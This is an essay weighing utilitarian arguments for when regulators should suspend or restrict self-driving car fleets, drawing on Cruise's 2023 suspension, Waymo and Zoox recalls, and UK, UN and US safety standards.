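This rough calculation uses invented numbers. Human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, and self-driving cars would take over a tenth of the driving. The cars are 10% safer than human drivers now and will be 75% safer in five years. Starting now saves 400 lives a year, or 2,000 over the five years. A 20-year ban beginning after those five years would cause 3,000 extra deaths a year, or 60,000 in all. Starting now is a mistake if it raises the chance of such a ban by more than about 3 percentage points. If practice on the road brings the 75% improvement forward by two years, starting now saves 7,200 lives, and the threshold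 rises to 12 percentage points. I doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of a ban to within ten percentage points, so the argument for starting early is less secure than RAND's totals suggest.

The other objection is that the people harmed may not be those who benefit. Suppose that out of 1,000 road deaths, 800 are people in vehicles and 200 are pedestrians. If self-driving cars changed those numbers to 660 and 240, total deaths would fall by 10%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 20%. An act utilitarian would accept that if the only alternative were to keep the cars off the road. But there are usually other options, such as lower speeds where people are walking, and a regulator who looks only at total deaths won't notice that they are needed.

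### Cruise and the missing footage

Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October 2023, just over three weeks after one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended the company's permits two days before the pause. Cruise said it paused the fleet partly to improve public trust.

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds for suspending Cruise. The first is that its cars were not safe for the public, since one had moved with a pedestrian underneath it. The second is that the company had misrepresented safety information. By the DMV's account, Cruise met the department's officials the day after the crash and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. Nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. The DMV learned this from another government agency and received the rest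 of the footage on 13 October.

On the first ground alone, the utilitarian case for a full suspension is weak, at least by Cruise's figures. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles, or 0.01 to 0.1 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. Even at the top of Cruise's range, its cars would have been worse than human drivers only if the rest of their driving caused more than about 0.11 such crashes per million miles.

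But the DMV couldn't have used this estimate, because Cruise reached it two days after the order. Outsiders also couldn't check the rest of Cruise's driving without its mileage. Cruise could have taken a less drastic step than stopping the fleet, by making its cars stay still after every collision until remote staff had looked at the scene. Instead, the driverless fleet kept running with the fault for more than three weeks while the company reviewed old driving data and ran simulations.

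Discovering a deception can justify a suspension that the crash itself would not. On the second ground, the DMV wrote that the omission hindered its ability to evaluate the cars' safety and so put the public at risk, which is an argument about consequences. A regulator gets much of its evidence about *q* and *r*<sub>*s*</sub> from the company. If the company has hidden one fault, it may have hidden others, so *q* should go up. Its reported injury rate is also less believable. If the regulator now thinks the true rate is 0.15 instead of 0.02, the threshold in the example falls from 47% to 20%.

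Suspending a fleet can also influence other companies. In the example, suspending a safe fleet for three months causes 5.4 more injuries, while fixing a fault one month sooner prevents 3.8. The suspension therefore prevents more injuries than it causes if it leads other companies to report and fix two such faults a month earlier than they would have.

A utilitarian should still ask whether a fine would work as well as stopping the fleet, without taking safe cars off the road. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 for a report to NHTSA that left out the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise had given NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct that report or a later one. NHTSA imposed a separate civil penalty of $1.5 million, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While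 AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*, which puts General Motors' losses on Cruise at more than $8 billion. Compared with those losses, the fines were probably too small to deter anyone. A much larger fine might have been a deterrent, but the DMV still would not have known whether the cars were safe.

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) let Cruise keep its permit to test with a safety driver and set no end date for the suspension. To get its other permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. This condition is better than a fixed term, which could end before the company had fixed the fault or keep a repaired fleet idle.

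Utilitarians and others may still disagree about whether to suspend a fleet over dishonesty that has no further consequences. Suppose a company hid a fault but has since fixed it, independent data show the cars are safe, and nobody else will ever hear of the deception. Someone who thinks liars forfeit their permission to operate would suspend the fleet, but an act utilitarian would not. But regulators are hardly ever sure of all three facts, so a utilitarian has good reason to let them suspend fleets for misrepresentation.

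### Recalls that left the cars running

In the United States, a recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect. When a company owns its whole fleet, a recall usually means a software update, and the cars may stay in service throughout.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles that could drive past stopped school buses. The software had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the update, it could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Its engineers identified the cause in October and finished updating the fleet by 17 November. The company decided on the recall on 2 December,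 after its Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

The human injury rate is the right comparison for deciding whether to stop the fleet, and Waymo's published rate is far below it, so the suspension test would have let these cars continue. But that doesn't excuse the fault, because repairing the cars was better than either driving them with the fault or parking them. A regulator can therefore reasonably demand a repair even when the fleet's injury rate is below the human one and average casualties are falling.

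The update didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff a query about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a remote agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five human drivers. A fix to the software's priorities could not have prevented this error, because the software had requested the right information and the agent answered incorrectly.

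Austin's school district had already asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. The district's letter listed 19 incidents, five of which happened after Waymo had assured it that updates were in place (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*).

I doubt the district's partial ban would have passed the test. If Waymos drove 100,000 miles a week at those times, replacing them with human drivers would cause about 0.018 more serious injuries a week at the rates in the example. With one illegal pass a week, the ban would be worthwhile only if each pass had more than about a 1 in 56 chance of seriously injuring someone. The real risk seems lower than that, because the cars' sensors still detect children. If the cars avoided only the streets where buses were stopping, and these made up a twentieth of the miles, the restriction would be worthwhile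 at a risk above about 1 in 1,100. I'm much less sure that the real risk was below that.

Waymo used partial bans for two other faults in 2026. On 20 April, an empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on the same day the company restricted driving at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

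The other fault concerned construction zones on freeways. In April, six Waymos drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into closed freeway sections. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve its cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day until it could find and address the causes, and began to resume it on 25 June with new software. These restrictions are close to the partial ban in the example. The second set of incidents also shows that a company can lift a restriction too early if it has dealt with the known cases but not with all their causes.

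Zoox recalled the software in all 105 of its public robotaxis after one incident. On 20 June 2026, an empty car drove through heavy smoke into a fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones, braked hard and stopped. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), nobody was injured and the company found no similar event. Zoox strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires and released new software on 15 July.

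One harmless incident can justify a recall when the fleet could soon grow. NHTSA has allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, so an unrepaired fault could soon affect many more cars. Pausing a fleet is also least disruptive while it is small. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week earlier, the top American car safety official had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders.

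### How safe is safe enough?

Official rules give a standard for letting cars onto the road, but say much less about when to take them off.

Britain has the clearest standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer with them than without them (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The government consulted on a draft until 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to go to Parliament next year.

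The second aim is nearly the utilitarian test, but the first can conflict with it. If average drivers cause 0.2 serious injuries per million miles and careful ones cause 0.1, a fleet that causes 0.15 would make the roads safer and still fail the first aim. An act utilitarian would let that fleet drive, unless refusing permission would soon lead to a better fleet.

The United Nations' vehicle regulation forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. A system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and manufacturers must defend that claim with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). They must also monitor and report how their cars perform after deployment (UN News, 2026). The draft set no single "bright-line" measure of performance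 (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Countries such as Canada must pass their own regulations before the rules bind anyone there.

The United States has no federal performance standards for automated driving yet. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to help develop them. The agency wants to finish standards for driving competence before the current presidential term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. The term ends in January 2029, probably before the consortium's three years are up. NHTSA has also withdrawn its proposal for a voluntary national oversight programme, as Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports.

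None of the published descriptions of these rules gives a casualty rate at which a fleet must stop. California's DMV can suspend a permit immediately for an "unreasonable risk" to the public, but it has to judge which risks are unreasonable.

A number would be easy enough to write for a large fleet. In the example, the fleet would have 0.2 serious injuries a month without the fault and 4 with it. Suppose the regulator starts with a 5% suspicion, and injuries happen independently. After *k* serious injuries in a month, the odds of a fault are

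$$\frac{1}{19}\times 20^k\, e^{-3.8}$$

Two injuries bring the probability of the fault to 32%, and three bring it to 90%. Since the threshold for stopping is 47%, the fleet should stop at the third injury. A fleet without the fault would have three injuries in a month only about once in 70 years.

This rule would not have helped with Cruise, where one crash revealed the fault. It would also rarely stop a small fleet, which could drive for years with a serious fault before it injured three people in a month. A regulator could use this threshold as an extra trigger and still investigate single incidents. The regulator would also need a way to check the count, because a company with two serious injuries that month would have a strong reason not to report a third.
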